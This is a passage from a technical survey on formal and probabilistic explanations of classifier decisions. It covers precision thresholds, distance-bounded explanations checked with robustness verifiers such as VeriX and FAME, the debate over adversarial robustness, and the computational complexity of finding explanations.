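| spambase | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| texture | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The most favourable case was *spambase*, where allowing 5% of completions to fail (a threshold of 0.95) halved the average explanation length, and allowing 10% cut it by two thirds. On four of the other datasets, a threshold of 0.95 shortened explanations by less than 10%.

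The savings are small partly because a single exception can exceed the allowed error. The lender's feature space has only 16 points, so under a uniform distribution one exception lowers precision by at least 1/16, or 6.25%. At τ = 0.95 the lender's probabilistic explanations are therefore the same as its abductive ones. The same thing seems to have happened on *corral*, a dataset with six features that Izza and colleagues explained using decision diagrams. The smallest explanations had three features at τ = 1 and 0.95, and two at 0.90, where average precision was 93.8%. If the features are binary, fixing two leaves 16 completions, and one exception among them gives a precision of 15/16, which rounds to 93.8%.

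Results for other classifiers were just as mixed. For a decision diagram trained on *lending*, which has nine features, the average explanation shrank from 8.0 features at τ = 1 to 7.8 at 0.95 and 7.2 at 0.90. For a naive Bayes classifier that tells edible from poisonous mushrooms, the deletion algorithm cut explanations from 10.7 features to 5.1 at τ = 0.95. Allowing exceptions can make an explanation short enough for a person to hold in memory, but for some classifiers it barely reduces the length.

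### When fixing a feature lowers precision

The deletion algorithm is less reliable here than under entailment because precision can fall when we fix another feature. Suppose a classifier has two features, each equally likely to be A, B or C, and outputs "yes" if both are A or neither is. We want to explain the "yes" for the input (A, A).

| Fixed features | Completions | Completions with "yes" | Precision |
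|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 5 | 0.56 |
| either one | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With nothing fixed, the five "yes" points are (A, A) and the four points that contain no A. Fixing one feature at A excludes those four, so the classifier outputs "yes" only if the other feature is also A.

Let τ be 0.5. The deletion algorithm starts with both features fixed. Freeing either one lowers precision to 0.33, so the algorithm keeps both. But the empty set also passes, with a precision of 0.56. The pair is therefore not subset-minimal, only what Izza and colleagues call locally minimal, meaning that no single feature can be dropped. The pair suggests that both values were needed, whereas the empty set passes because most inputs get a "yes" anyway.

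A single pass can even miss a feature that could be dropped on its own. Take the classifier that outputs 1 if feature A is on or feature B is off, with both on in the input, and let τ be 0.7. If the algorithm tries freeing A first, precision falls to 0.5, so it keeps A. It then frees B, which raises precision to 1, and returns "A is on". It could now free A as well, because the empty set has a precision of 0.75, but it has already moved past A. Izza and colleagues describe the output of one pass as locally minimal, which isn't true here. Repeating the pass until nothing more can be dropped would fix this, but not the example with (A, A), where no feature can be dropped on its own. To be sure a set is subset-minimal, an algorithm may have to consider removing several features at once, and Bassan and colleagues note that this makes the task hard even for decision trees.

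These failures were rare. Izza and colleagues checked the sets that the deletion algorithm returned for decision trees and decision diagrams, with thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95. At least 94% were subset-minimal for every combination of dataset and threshold. On average, the sets were at most 0.2 features longer than the smallest explanations. For these models, calling an explanation "minimal" is usually accurate, but a user can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is an exception.

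*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) avoids the problem by instead measuring the probability that a random input both matches the explanation and gets a different prediction. For the input (A, A), this probability is 4/9 with nothing fixed, 2/9 with one feature fixed and 0 with both fixed. It never rises when we fix another feature, so for decision trees one pass of the deletion algorithm is enough to find a subset-minimal set. However, an explanation can pass just because few inputs match it. One example in the paper uses a tolerance of 3%. If all features are yes-or-no and uniform, any six fixed features match only one input in 64, or 1.6%, so they would pass at that tolerance even if almost every matching input got a different prediction.

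Averaging precision over all inputs, instead of calculating it for one, also prevents it from falling when we fix another feature, as Bassan and colleagues prove. In the example with A, B and C, the average rises from 0.51 with nothing fixed to 0.56 with one feature fixed and 1 with both. But it shows which features determine the classifier's decisions in general, so it doesn't give a rejected applicant an explanation of their own rejection.

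### Learning the distribution from data

Izza and colleagues treat all completions as equally likely, so pregnant men count as much as ordinary patients. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) learn D from data using a probabilistic circuit, a model that can calculate exactly how likely some feature values are given others. For the lender, such a model could preserve the link between income and employment, which the Anchors sampler breaks.

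Calculating precision exactly is still too hard for most combinations of classifier and learned distribution. Wang and colleagues therefore use the expected prediction, which is easier to compute for several types of model, including boosted trees. Many classifiers produce a score g(z) and choose the positive class if the score is at least some cutoff T. The expected prediction is the average score of the completions:

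$$\mathrm{EP}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\, g(z) \mid z_S = x_S \,\right]$$

For an input in the positive class, this gives a lower bound on precision:

$$\text{precision} \ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{EP}(S) - T}{U - T}$$

where U is at least as high as the score of any completion. To see why, call the precision p. Completions that keep the prediction have scores of at most U, and the others have scores below T, so the average can't exceed pU + (1 − p)T. Rearranging gives the bound.

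Suppose the lender's classifier scores everyone it approves at 0.9 and everyone it rejects at 0.2, with a cutoff of 0.5. Under the uniform distribution, "high income" has an expected prediction of (7 × 0.9 + 0.2)/8 ≈ 0.81. The bound guarantees a precision of at least 0.78, and the true value is 0.875. If approved applicants scored only 0.55, precision would be the same, but the guarantee would drop to 0.125.

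Wang and colleagues see this sensitivity to scores as an advantage, because precision counts a narrow approval the same as a confident one. A doctor may care more about how likely a patient is to have cancer than about a yes-or-no answer. However, the set with the highest expected prediction isn't always the most precise. If six of a set's eight equally likely completions score 1.0 and the other two score 0.45, its expected prediction is 0.86, higher than for "high income", but its precision is only 0.75.

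Their method fixes the number of features and searches for the set with the highest expected prediction. They tested it on a version of *adult* with 11 features, few enough to find the shortest strict explanations by brute force. Those explanations averaged 4.3 features. Explanations with two features had an average precision of 0.95, and those with three had 0.98. For two features, precision had a standard deviation of 0.08 and can't exceed 1, so many of those explanations must have had a precision below 0.95.

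On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, anchors with a threshold of 0.95 had an average precision of 0.66 under the learned distribution. The new method's explanations averaged 0.86 with the same number of pixels, and ten pixels were enough for 0.99. This comparison favours the new method because it used the learned distribution to choose its pixels, while Anchors drew its samples from a different one. On *adult*, anchors did as well as the new method, with an average of two features and a precision of 0.98.

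The precisions in these tests are also estimates, based for the images on 10,000 samples per explanation. The proven bound was high only for some of the larger explanations. So although the method comes with a guarantee, most of the evidence that short explanations are precise still comes from sampling.

### Weighted explanations

A list of fixed features doesn't show how much each one affected the prediction or in which direction. In an example from Koriche and colleagues, a bank offers a customer a loan at 8% interest. Her low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and her short credit history +11. A list of only "debt ratio" and "credit history" wouldn't show that they had opposite effects.

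Koriche and colleagues therefore replace the set of features with a list of weights, w. They code each feature as +1 or −1 and, for a classifier, do the same with the output. An explanation can have at most k weights that aren't zero, and the weighted sum for the input x must equal the model's output, so w · x = f(x). An input z matches the explanation if it has the same sum as x. Precision is then

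$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\left[\, f(z) = f(x) \mid w \cdot z = w \cdot x \,\right]$$

For models that output a number, a squared error takes the place of this probability.

Any set of fixed features can be written in this form. For the applicant with all four favourable features, weights of ½ each on high income and low debt add up to 1 only for people who have both, so this is the same explanation as "high income and low debt".

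Other weights let one feature make up for another, so more inputs match. Suppose a second applicant has a high income and a job but high debt. If high income, employment and low debt each have a weight of 1, the applicant's sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Anyone with exactly two of the three favourable features has the same sum. The explanation correctly implies that low debt can make up for having no job, but it also matches people with low incomes, low debt and jobs, whom the lender rejects. Its precision is 2/3 under the uniform distribution, whereas fixing the applicant's values for the same three features would give 1. Weights can therefore make an explanation more informative but less precise.

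The distribution has an adjustable parameter, σ:

$$D(z) \propto e^{-\sigma\, d(z,x)}$$

where d(z, x) is the number of features in which z differs from x. This is equivalent to letting each feature change independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ). When σ = 0, that probability is one half and D is uniform. It falls to about 27% when σ = 1 and 15% when σ = 1.75, so the samples become more concentrated around x. A large σ works somewhat like a distance bound, but distant completions keep a small probability instead of being excluded.

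Finding the most precise weights directly is computationally hard, so Koriche and colleagues minimise a different quantity, the fidelity error. This is a quarter of the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output, taken over all of D and not just the inputs that match the explanation. They prove that

$$1 - \text{precision} \ \le\ (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}$$

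The factor reflects the worst case, in which all the errors fall on matching inputs. With five weights, it is 32 for the uniform distribution, 4.8 when σ = 1 and 1.3 when σ = 3.

They tested the method on small neural networks for eight classification datasets, with five weights and σ = 1. The average fidelity error was at least 0.10 on every dataset, so at these averages the bound guarantees a precision of about 0.5 at best. Measured precision was much higher, from about 0.78 to 0.99, but exceeded 0.95 on only one dataset. LIME, which also produces weights, was less precise on all eight. The researchers compared only methods that produce weights, so the tests don't show whether weighted explanations are more precise than plain sets of five features.

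### Who chooses the threshold and the distribution?

The strongest objection to probabilistic explanations is that somebody has to choose τ and D, and an exact calculation doesn't make either choice less arbitrary. Izza and colleagues conclude from their naive Bayes tests that 0.95 is a good threshold, because it gave short explanations with high precision. Those criteria don't measure how much harm the exceptions do. If 10,000 people match an explanation with a precision of 0.95, 500 of them get a different decision, and they may have something in common. For instance, every exception to the lender's rule "high income" is a non-citizen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold for the expected prediction can be hard to choose. Fixing the number of features instead avoids that choice, but some explanations are then much less precise than others.

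The choice of D can matter even more. A uniform distribution may look neutral, but it gives impossible inputs the same weight as common ones. A learned distribution depends on the data and on how well the model fits them. In the method of Koriche and colleagues, the user sets σ to decide how local the explanation should be. For the applicant with four favourable features, σ has the following effect on the precision of "high income" and of an explanation that names no features:

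| σ | Chance that each free feature changes | Precision of "high income" | Precision with nothing fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.438 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.981 | 0.717 |
| 1.75 | 0.15 | 0.997 | 0.849 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.9999 | 0.952 |

At τ = 0.95, "high income" fails when σ = 0 and passes when σ = 1. When σ = 3, even the empty explanation passes, because most samples are so similar to the applicant that the lender approves them anyway. For any threshold below 1, a large enough σ makes every set of features pass.

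Entailment requires neither a threshold τ nor a distribution D, although someone must still decide which inputs belong in feature space. With probabilistic explanations, a lender that wants to cite only income could try different distributions until "high income" met the threshold, then accurately report its precision under that distribution. Setting τ and D before computing any explanations would prevent this, but people could still disagree about which distribution to use.

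## What does a distance bound guarantee, and how far does it scale?

Like entailment, the distance standard needs neither a threshold nor a distribution, but it tests only the completions within a distance ε of the input. Researchers adopted this restriction partly because it lets them explain neural networks too large for an entailment check.

The meaning of ε depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The table shows how far the lender's counterexample is from our applicant under four common norms, with each yes-or-no feature coded as 1 or 0.

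| Norm | What it measures | Distance to the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀ | number of features that changed | 3 |
| ℓ₁ | sum of all changes | 3 |
| ℓ₂ | straight-line distance | 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 1 |

"High income" is therefore sufficient within distance 2 under ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, but not under ℓ₂ or ℓ∞. Work on images mostly uses ℓ∞, which lets every free pixel change by up to ε. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ε of 0.05 lets each free pixel get lighter or darker by up to 5% of the full range. ℓ∞ is useless for the lender's yes-or-no features. When ε is below 1, none of them can change, so even an explanation that names no features counts as sufficient. When ε is 1, every free feature can change, and the standard is the same as entailment.

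### What happens as ε grows

Increasing ε only adds completions to the test, so a valid explanation can become invalid but not the reverse. For the lender under ℓ₀, the three pairs that meet the entailment standard replace "high income" as the minimal explanations when ε reaches 3.

The number of minimal explanations can also fall as ε grows. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a classifier with two features, both equal to 1 in the input, whose prediction changes if both drop to 0.5 or if either drops to 0. Under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.5, fixing either feature is enough, so there are two minimal explanations. With ε = 1, both features have to stay fixed, so there is only one.

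In *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of ε on systems in which a small neural network labels parts of an image and a logical program combines the labels. In one task, the network labels each of the 25 cells of a grid as empty, player, ghost or flag, and the program finds the shortest path from the player to the flag. The explanation first identifies the cells that the program's answer depends on, then the pixels the network needs in each of those cells.

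Across six tasks, the explanations fixed about 16% of all pixels with ε = 1, which is equivalent to entailment, and about 9% with an ε of 0.2 or 0.3. These percentages are low largely because the program ignores most of the image. In the grid task, its answer depended on an average of 4.4 cells, and the explanations fixed about 91% of the pixels in those cells with ε = 1 and 58% with ε = 0.2. The smaller ε didn't save much time. An explanation in the grid task took about ten minutes with ε = 0.2 and eight with ε = 1, and in the other tasks the times differed by less than half a minute in either direction.

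### Using robustness tools to find explanations

A classifier is robust within distance ε of an input if every input that close gets the same prediction. An input within ε that gets a different prediction is an adversarial example. Tiny changes to an image can flip a neural network's prediction, so researchers have put a lot of work into verifiers, programs that either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists.

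Huang and Marques-Silva showed that the same programs can check explanations. If we hold the features in S fixed and use the verifier to search for an adversarial example, any example it finds shows that S is not sufficient. If it proves that none exists, S is sufficient within ε. The deletion algorithm can therefore use a verifier instead of a solver.

The verifier has to let users fix some features, report only genuine adversarial examples and find one whenever one exists. In practice, it may run out of time before it finds an adversarial example or rules one out. The algorithm then keeps the feature being tested fixed, as if the verifier had found one. The resulting explanation is still sufficient, but it may include features that aren't needed.

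Huang and Marques-Silva tested this on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, while earlier methods could handle only about 20. They set ε to 0.05 and 0.1, and the larger value took longer because the verifier had more space to search. However, these networks have only five input features, so each explanation took five calls to the verifier, with a limit of 80 minutes per call. The experiment shows that the method can handle larger networks, but it didn't test inputs with hundreds of features.

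The link also means that progress on explanations depends on progress in verification. Marques-Silva says that finding an explanation is about as hard as deciding robustness, apart from the effect of the number of features.

### From words to pixels

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes an earlier method by La Malfa and colleagues for text sentiment classifiers. It mainly lets each free word change to one of a fixed number of similar words, so a text has only finitely many completions. Pixels can take a continuous range of values, so images need a verifier that can handle infinitely many completions.

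VeriX runs the deletion algorithm on pixels, using the verifier Marabou. As under entailment, the order in which it tries to free pixels matters. VeriX blacks out or inverts each pixel by itself, records how much the network's confidence changes, and then tries to free the least influential pixels first. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.05, this order gave explanations averaging 181 of the 784 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order.

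Many of the pixels in the explanation are in the black background. A network may recognise a "2" partly because some places have no ink, since ink there could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". When the verifier completes its check, each pixel in the explanation also comes with a counterexample, which shows the user which digit the network might otherwise have predicted.

Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with Anchors. They pasted 1,000 other images behind each anchor, and only 37 of 100 anchors for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs kept the prediction every time. They list VeriX's explanations as 100% robust, but only for changes of at most 5% per pixel for digits and 0.5% for signs, whereas pasting in another image can change a pixel from black to white. The results show that anchors have exceptions, but not that VeriX's explanations would pass the same test.

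VeriX took about three minutes per digit and 14 minutes per traffic sign, compared with 13 and 26 seconds for Anchors. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a faster successor, VeriX+. It tests half the pixels together instead of checking them one at a time. If there is no counterexample, it frees them all. Otherwise, it splits the group and tries again. This gives the same explanation as the one-by-one search. It takes only two checks if no pixel matters, but more than the one-by-one search if nearly all of them do.

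VeriX+ also improves the order in which pixels are tested. For each pixel, it calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that pixel changes by up to ε, and it tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first. Within each check, it starts with the class ranked second by the network, because a counterexample is most likely to fall in that class. The reported gains include explanations that are 38% smaller on traffic signs and take 90% less time on digits.

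### Freeing many pixels at once

Features that are unnecessary one at a time can matter together, as debt, employment and citizenship do for our applicant. So although testing every pixel separately, in parallel, would be faster still, we can't then free all the pixels that pass.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, solve this problem with bounds that add up. Let c be the predicted class, i a rival class and A the set of pixels to free. A standard verification technique replaces the network with a simpler linear function that is guaranteed to overestimate the rival's lead. This gives

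$$f_i(z) - f_c(z) \ \le\ b_i + \sum_{j \in A} a_{i,j}$$

where bᵢ is the estimated lead for the original image and aᵢⱼ is the most that pixel j can add to it. If the right-hand side is at most zero for every rival, no rival can overtake the predicted class, and we can free all the pixels in A together.

Each rival therefore has a budget of −bᵢ, and every freed pixel uses up some of it. In an example from the paper, two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20. Freeing pixel 1 uses 2 of the first budget and 8 of the second, pixel 2 uses 7 and 4, and pixel 3 uses 3 and 3. The algorithm finds the largest share of either budget that each pixel would use, and starts with the pixel for which that share is smallest, which is pixel 3 at 30%. Freeing pixel 1 as well brings the totals to 5 and 11, within both budgets. Freeing pixel 2 too would bring the first total to 12, over the budget of 10, so pixel 2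 stays fixed.

The estimates can be very loose when every pixel is allowed to change. FAME therefore first limits how many pixels can change, which gives tighter bounds, and frees as many as those bounds allow. It then recalculates the bounds with those pixels free and repeats the process. The table compares average results for FAME and VeriX+ on the same networks.

| Network | ε | VeriX+ size | VeriX+ time | FAME size | FAME time |
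|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, fully connected | 0.05 | 280 | 14 s | 225 | 9 s |
| digits, convolutional | 0.05 | 160 | 57 s | 122 | 6 s |
| traffic signs, fully connected | 0.01 | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 5 s |
| traffic signs, convolutional | 0.01 | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 7 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. Its explanations were larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller. They aren't guaranteed to be minimal, because a loose bound can keep an unnecessary pixel fixed. A final run of VeriX+ removes such pixels, but it shortened the average explanation by at most nine pixels and raised the time for the convolutional traffic-sign network to 138 seconds.

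These networks are small. The fully connected digit network has two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and the traffic-sign networks distinguish only the ten most common signs. The averages also leave out images on which the network was already robust, whose explanations would have been empty.

The solver-based method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces computation by running the checks on a simplified version of the network and adding detail back when it isn't precise enough.

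The largest network that Boumazouza and colleagues explained is a small residual network, with five convolutional layers, that classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. They used an ε of 2/255, less than 1% of a pixel's range. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of FAME freed only about five pixels, but repeated rounds freed an average of 476 and took about 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. The paper also gives an average of 241 for the full method, which adds steps that can only free more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different sets of images. By these averages, the explanations fix between 54% and 76% of the photograph to guarantee the prediction against changes that people would hardly notice.

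### Who chooses ε?

None of these experiments bases ε on how much real inputs vary. Boumazouza and colleagues mostly used values from earlier work to compare results. For the photographs, they used the size of change that the network had been trained to resist. Huang and Marques-Silva say the choice depends on how widely the explanation should apply or how much robustness the user wants.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ε is hard to choose. For one handwritten "0", the network was robust to changes of 1%, so the explanation was empty, while at 100% very few pixels could be free. A small enough ε makes any set of features pass, provided the input isn't exactly on the boundary between two classes. A large σ in the method of Koriche and colleagues has the same effect. Wu and colleagues suggest showing the user a colour map of how the explanation changes with ε. The lender could report that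 "high income" holds for up to two changes but not for three. The choice of ε is then no longer hidden, but somebody still has to decide whether two changes are enough.

With numerical features, the units also matter. If a lender measures income in thousands of dollars and age in years, an ε of 5 under ℓ∞ covers changes of up to $5,000 in income and five years in age. Measuring income in dollars would reduce the $5,000 to $5 without changing the classifier or the applicant. Scaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 removes the dependence on units, but a single applicant with an enormous income would then make the same ε cover a larger change in income for everyone.

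### What a small ball contains

The inputs within distance ε of an image form a "ball" around it that leaves out most of the ways real images vary. Shifting a digit one pixel to the right changes many pixels along its edges from nearly black to nearly white. These changes are far larger than an ε of 0.05, so the explanation doesn't guarantee anything about the shifted image, even though people would see the same digit.

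VeriX's guarantee applies only if the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values, so it doesn't cover some small changes to an image. Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. They used ε = 5% and suggested that modest changes, such as in brightness due to the weather, wouldn't affect the estimate much. But a change in the weather would also alter the pixels in the explanation. To cover a brightness change of up to 5% across the whole image, the network would have to be robust with every pixel free, and the explanation would then be empty.

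The ball also contains images that no camera would produce, since almost every image in it is the original with random speckles added. Wu and colleagues suggest that a suitable ε can keep the counterexamples realistic, but making ε smaller only makes the speckles fainter. Off-manifold inputs are therefore still a problem, although those in the ball look much more like the original than the inputs that entailment covers.

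People usually care about speckled images because an attacker could create them. An attacker who can alter the image has no reason to leave the explanation's pixels unchanged, so security depends on whether the whole image is robust. A distance-restricted explanation is more useful for identifying which pixels must stay fixed for the prediction to withstand small changes elsewhere.

People could also easily misread such an explanation by forgetting its distance limit. "High income" explains our applicant's approval within distance 2, but a reader might wrongly apply it to the rejected high earner at distance 3. An entailed explanation applies to anyone who matches it, whereas a distance-restricted one applies only to matching people within ε of the original applicant, so it has to state the original input, the norm and ε.

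### The dispute over robustness

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that much of the work on robustness is misguided. Any classifier with numerical features and more than one possible prediction has a boundary where the prediction changes. However small ε is, some inputs within ε of each other lie on opposite sides of that boundary and get different predictions, so no such classifier is robust everywhere.

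For example, suppose a classifier has one feature and changes its prediction at about 0.6946. The closest training example is 0.7, so a test on the training data would find the classifier robust for any ε below about 0.0054, even though a test at 0.6946 would find that it isn't robust for any ε. A search of 13 binarised networks for digits and photographs found two neighbouring inputs with different predictions in every network, usually within a few seconds.

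They conclude that competitions and certificates that test robustness at sampled inputs are misleading, because other inputs will always fail. This is a good argument against calling a whole classifier robust after testing some inputs, but it doesn't show that a proof for one input is wrong. Marques-Silva takes this milder view in a 2024 survey, accepting that tools can correctly decide robustness for a given input but not for all inputs.

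The argument against certificates is also weaker than it looks, because Izza and Marques-Silva replace the definition of certified robustness they quote with a much stricter one. The quoted definition requires the prediction to be constant within "some set around" each input, and that set could be smaller for inputs near the boundary. Their version uses the same fixed ε for every input. An input at 0.7 can have a valid certificate for 0.005 even though an input at 0.695 can't.

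Izza and Marques-Silva argue against testing only realistic inputs sampled from the distribution of real data, because researchers have to infer this distribution from a tiny part of feature space and because an unlikely input is still possible. They also mention using constraints to exclude impossible inputs, as researchers already do for explanations, but leave this to future work.

Distance-restricted explanations are still useful, and the paper recommends them as a good use of robustness tools. Each explanation covers only one input, and more features have to stay fixed if that input is close to the decision boundary. A summary of many explanations also covers only the inputs that were explained. If a lender proves that 1,000 applicants have short explanations within ε, the next applicant may still not have one.

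### Allowing rare exceptions within the ball

A distance bound can be combined with a precision threshold. S then has to satisfy

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\left[\, f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S,\ \lVert z - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon \,\right] \ge \tau$$

Narodytska and colleagues measured something similar when they counted only completions closer to the original row. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest investigating whether robustness tools with probabilistic guarantees could help compute explanations. Such tools might handle larger networks because they don't have to rule out every counterexample.

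For images, though, the combined standard can be far weaker than the worst-case one, even with the same ε. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 784 pixels by either 1 or −1, adds up the results and predicts "yes" if the total is above zero. The total for one image is 5, and each free pixel can move up or down by at most 0.05. If all the changes push the total down, they can lower it by 39.2, which is enough to flip the prediction. If the changes are random and independent, they mostly cancel out, so the total typically moves by about 0.8, and the chance that it drops by 5 is less than one in a billion.

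Under the worst-case standard, at most 99 pixels can be free, because changing 100 could lower the total by 5. The explanation has to fix the other 685 pixels, or 87% of the image. With τ = 0.95 and random changes, it doesn't have to fix any. The long explanation protects against changes chosen to flip the prediction, but the empty one is enough if the only concern is random noise.

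## How hard is it to check or find an explanation under each standard?

Worst-case and random standards take very different amounts of computing to check. To prove that no completion flips a prediction, an algorithm has to account for all of them, whereas a few hundred random completions are enough for a rough estimate of what fraction flip it. Checking a proposed explanation involves only one set of features, but finding the shortest explanation may involve checking many, since 20 features have more than a million subsets.

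Complexity theory describes how running time grows with the size of the problem, which here means the classifier and its features. Problems in the class P are easy in the sense that some algorithm's time grows no faster than a polynomial. The harder classes match the standards closely:

- NP contains yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that we can check quickly, such as "Does this explanation have a counterexample?"
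- coNP contains questions whose "no" answers have such a proof, such as "Is this explanation sufficient?"
- Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains questions about whether some choice survives every challenge, such as "Is there a set of at most k features with no counterexample?"
- #P contains counting problems, such as "How many completions keep the prediction?", and PP contains yes-or-no questions about whether such a count is high enough.
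- NPᴾᴾ, or NP with a counting oracle, contains questions about whether some choice makes a count high enough, such as "Is there a set of at most k features with a precision of at least τ?"

A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. To conclude that a hard problem has no fast algorithm, we have to assume that P and NP differ, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

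### Checking one explanation

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, linear classifiers and neural networks with yes-or-no features. Entailment is easy to check for the first two. The lender's rule is linear, since we can give high income 3 points and each other favourable answer 1 point, and approve anyone with at least 4. To check an explanation, we set every free feature to its least favourable value and add up the points, which covers all the completions in one calculation. "High income" gets 3 and fails, while "high income and low debt" gets 4 and passes.

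To check an explanation for a decision tree, we follow every path that agrees with the fixed features. The explanation is sufficient if all these paths end in the original class. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues point out in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) that this takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

For neural networks, the same check is coNP-complete, because a network can compute any logical formula. To compute the AND of n 0-or-1 inputs, a neuron adds them, subtracts n − 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 1 only if all the inputs are 1. A neuron computes NOT as 1 − x. If we build a network from a formula and pick an input that makes the formula false, an explanation with no fixed features is sufficient exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast way to check explanations would therefore give a fast way to solve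 any SAT problem.

The distance standard follows the same pattern. Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether changing at most k features can flip a prediction is easy for trees and linear classifiers but NP-complete for neural networks. Fixing some features removes them from the possible changes. Our applicant has 6 points and loses one for each unfavourable change to a feature other than income, so it takes three changes to bring the total below 4. Barceló and colleagues also proved, under a further assumption from complexity theory, that deciding whether k changes are enough gets harder as networks get deeper. For example, it is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, if the weights don't have too many digits.

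Computing exact precision is a counting problem. It is still easy for trees, because we can add up the completions on each path, but it is #P-complete for linear classifiers. Knowing the worst completion no longer helps, because we have to count every combination of free features that reaches the threshold, which is like counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit. If the points are small whole numbers, as the lender's are, the counting method for naive Bayes classifiers is fast here too.

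### Estimating precision by sampling

Sampling avoids the count. Suppose we draw n independent completions and find that a share p̂ of them keep the prediction. If the true precision is p, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat p - p| \ge t\,\right] \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

To keep this chance at or below α, we need

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, both t and α are 0.05, which gives 3.689/0.005 ≈ 737.8, or 738 samples. Each sample takes one run of the classifier. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so 738 runs are enough for the lender's four features and for an image with 784 pixels.

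Wäldchen and colleagues used this inequality to prove that checking a precision threshold becomes easy if we accept a gap. We then only have to distinguish sets with a precision of at least τ from sets that fall short by some margin γ, and we accept either answer in between. A smaller margin requires many more samples, because halving the error quadruples the number needed. To distinguish a precision of 0.951 from one of 0.949, the error has to be below 0.001, and the formula then requires about 1.8 million samples. Sharper bounds, such as those in Anchors, would require fewer, but still many.

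Sampling can also miss rare exceptions. In the population where 99% of high earners have jobs, the counterexample to "high income" has a probability of 0.0025. The chance of missing it in n samples is 0.9975ⁿ, so we need about 1,197 samples to reduce that chance to 5%. With 738 samples, we would miss it about 16% of the time, even though our estimate of the precision would be very accurate.

If none of n samples is an exception, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the exception rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.4% after 738 samples and three in a million after a million. If an explanation leaves 30 yes-or-no features free and has a single counterexample, a 95% chance of finding that counterexample requires about 3.2 billion uniform samples. Testing every completion once would take only a third as many runs and would show for certain whether a counterexample exists.

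The formula also assumes that we can draw completions. This is simple if the features are independent, because we can keep the fixed features and draw the others separately. Otherwise, the obvious method is rejection sampling, in which we draw whole inputs from D and discard those that don't match the explanation. A rule with a coverage of 1% matches one draw in 100, so 738 completions take about 73,800 draws. We don't have to run the classifier on the discarded inputs, so this may still be practical if a program can generate inputs quickly. But in a list of 10,000 past applications, only about 100 match, so we can't get 738 different completions. The Anchors sampler avoids this problem by overwriting features, which changes the distribution.

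In the counting experiment on binarised networks, Narodytska and colleagues note that rejection sampling would have worked very efficiently over the whole feature space. They used an approximate model counter instead because rejection sampling can fail when the inputs must also satisfy other constraints, such as being close to the instance.

### Finding a short explanation

Under entailment, the deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal explanation with one check per feature, so finding one is easy whenever checking is easy. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding a smallest explanation is NP-complete for decision trees and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks. It is easy for linear classifiers, because we can rank the features by how many points they contribute to the prediction and fix them in that order until the set is sufficient. For our applicant, a smallest explanation is income and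 any one of the other features. A decision tree has no such ranking, because a feature's effect depends on the branch.

Finding an explanation is still hard when the search is limited to very short ones. Trying every set of k features out of d takes roughly dᵏ checks. Koriche and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider which implies that, even for a simple type of neural network, probably no algorithm avoids an exponent that grows with k.

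With a precision threshold τ, checking a set of features means counting the inputs that share those features and get the same prediction. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021) that, for every τ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether any set of at most k features reaches the threshold is NPᴾᴾ-complete for logical circuits, which neural networks can imitate. Sampling can estimate the precision without this counting if we accept a gap between the precision levels we accept and reject, but we still have to search for the set.

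Their proof shows why the choice is so hard. It turns any logical formula into a classifier that has several copies of each variable and treats a variable as true only if all its copies are on. In the input to be explained, every copy is on. An explanation that fixes a variable's copies therefore makes the variable true, while one that leaves them free makes it almost certainly false, because at least one copy is likely to be off. With 20 variables and τ = 0.95, nine copies of each are enough. Choosing which features to fix therefore amounts to choosing a solution to the formula.

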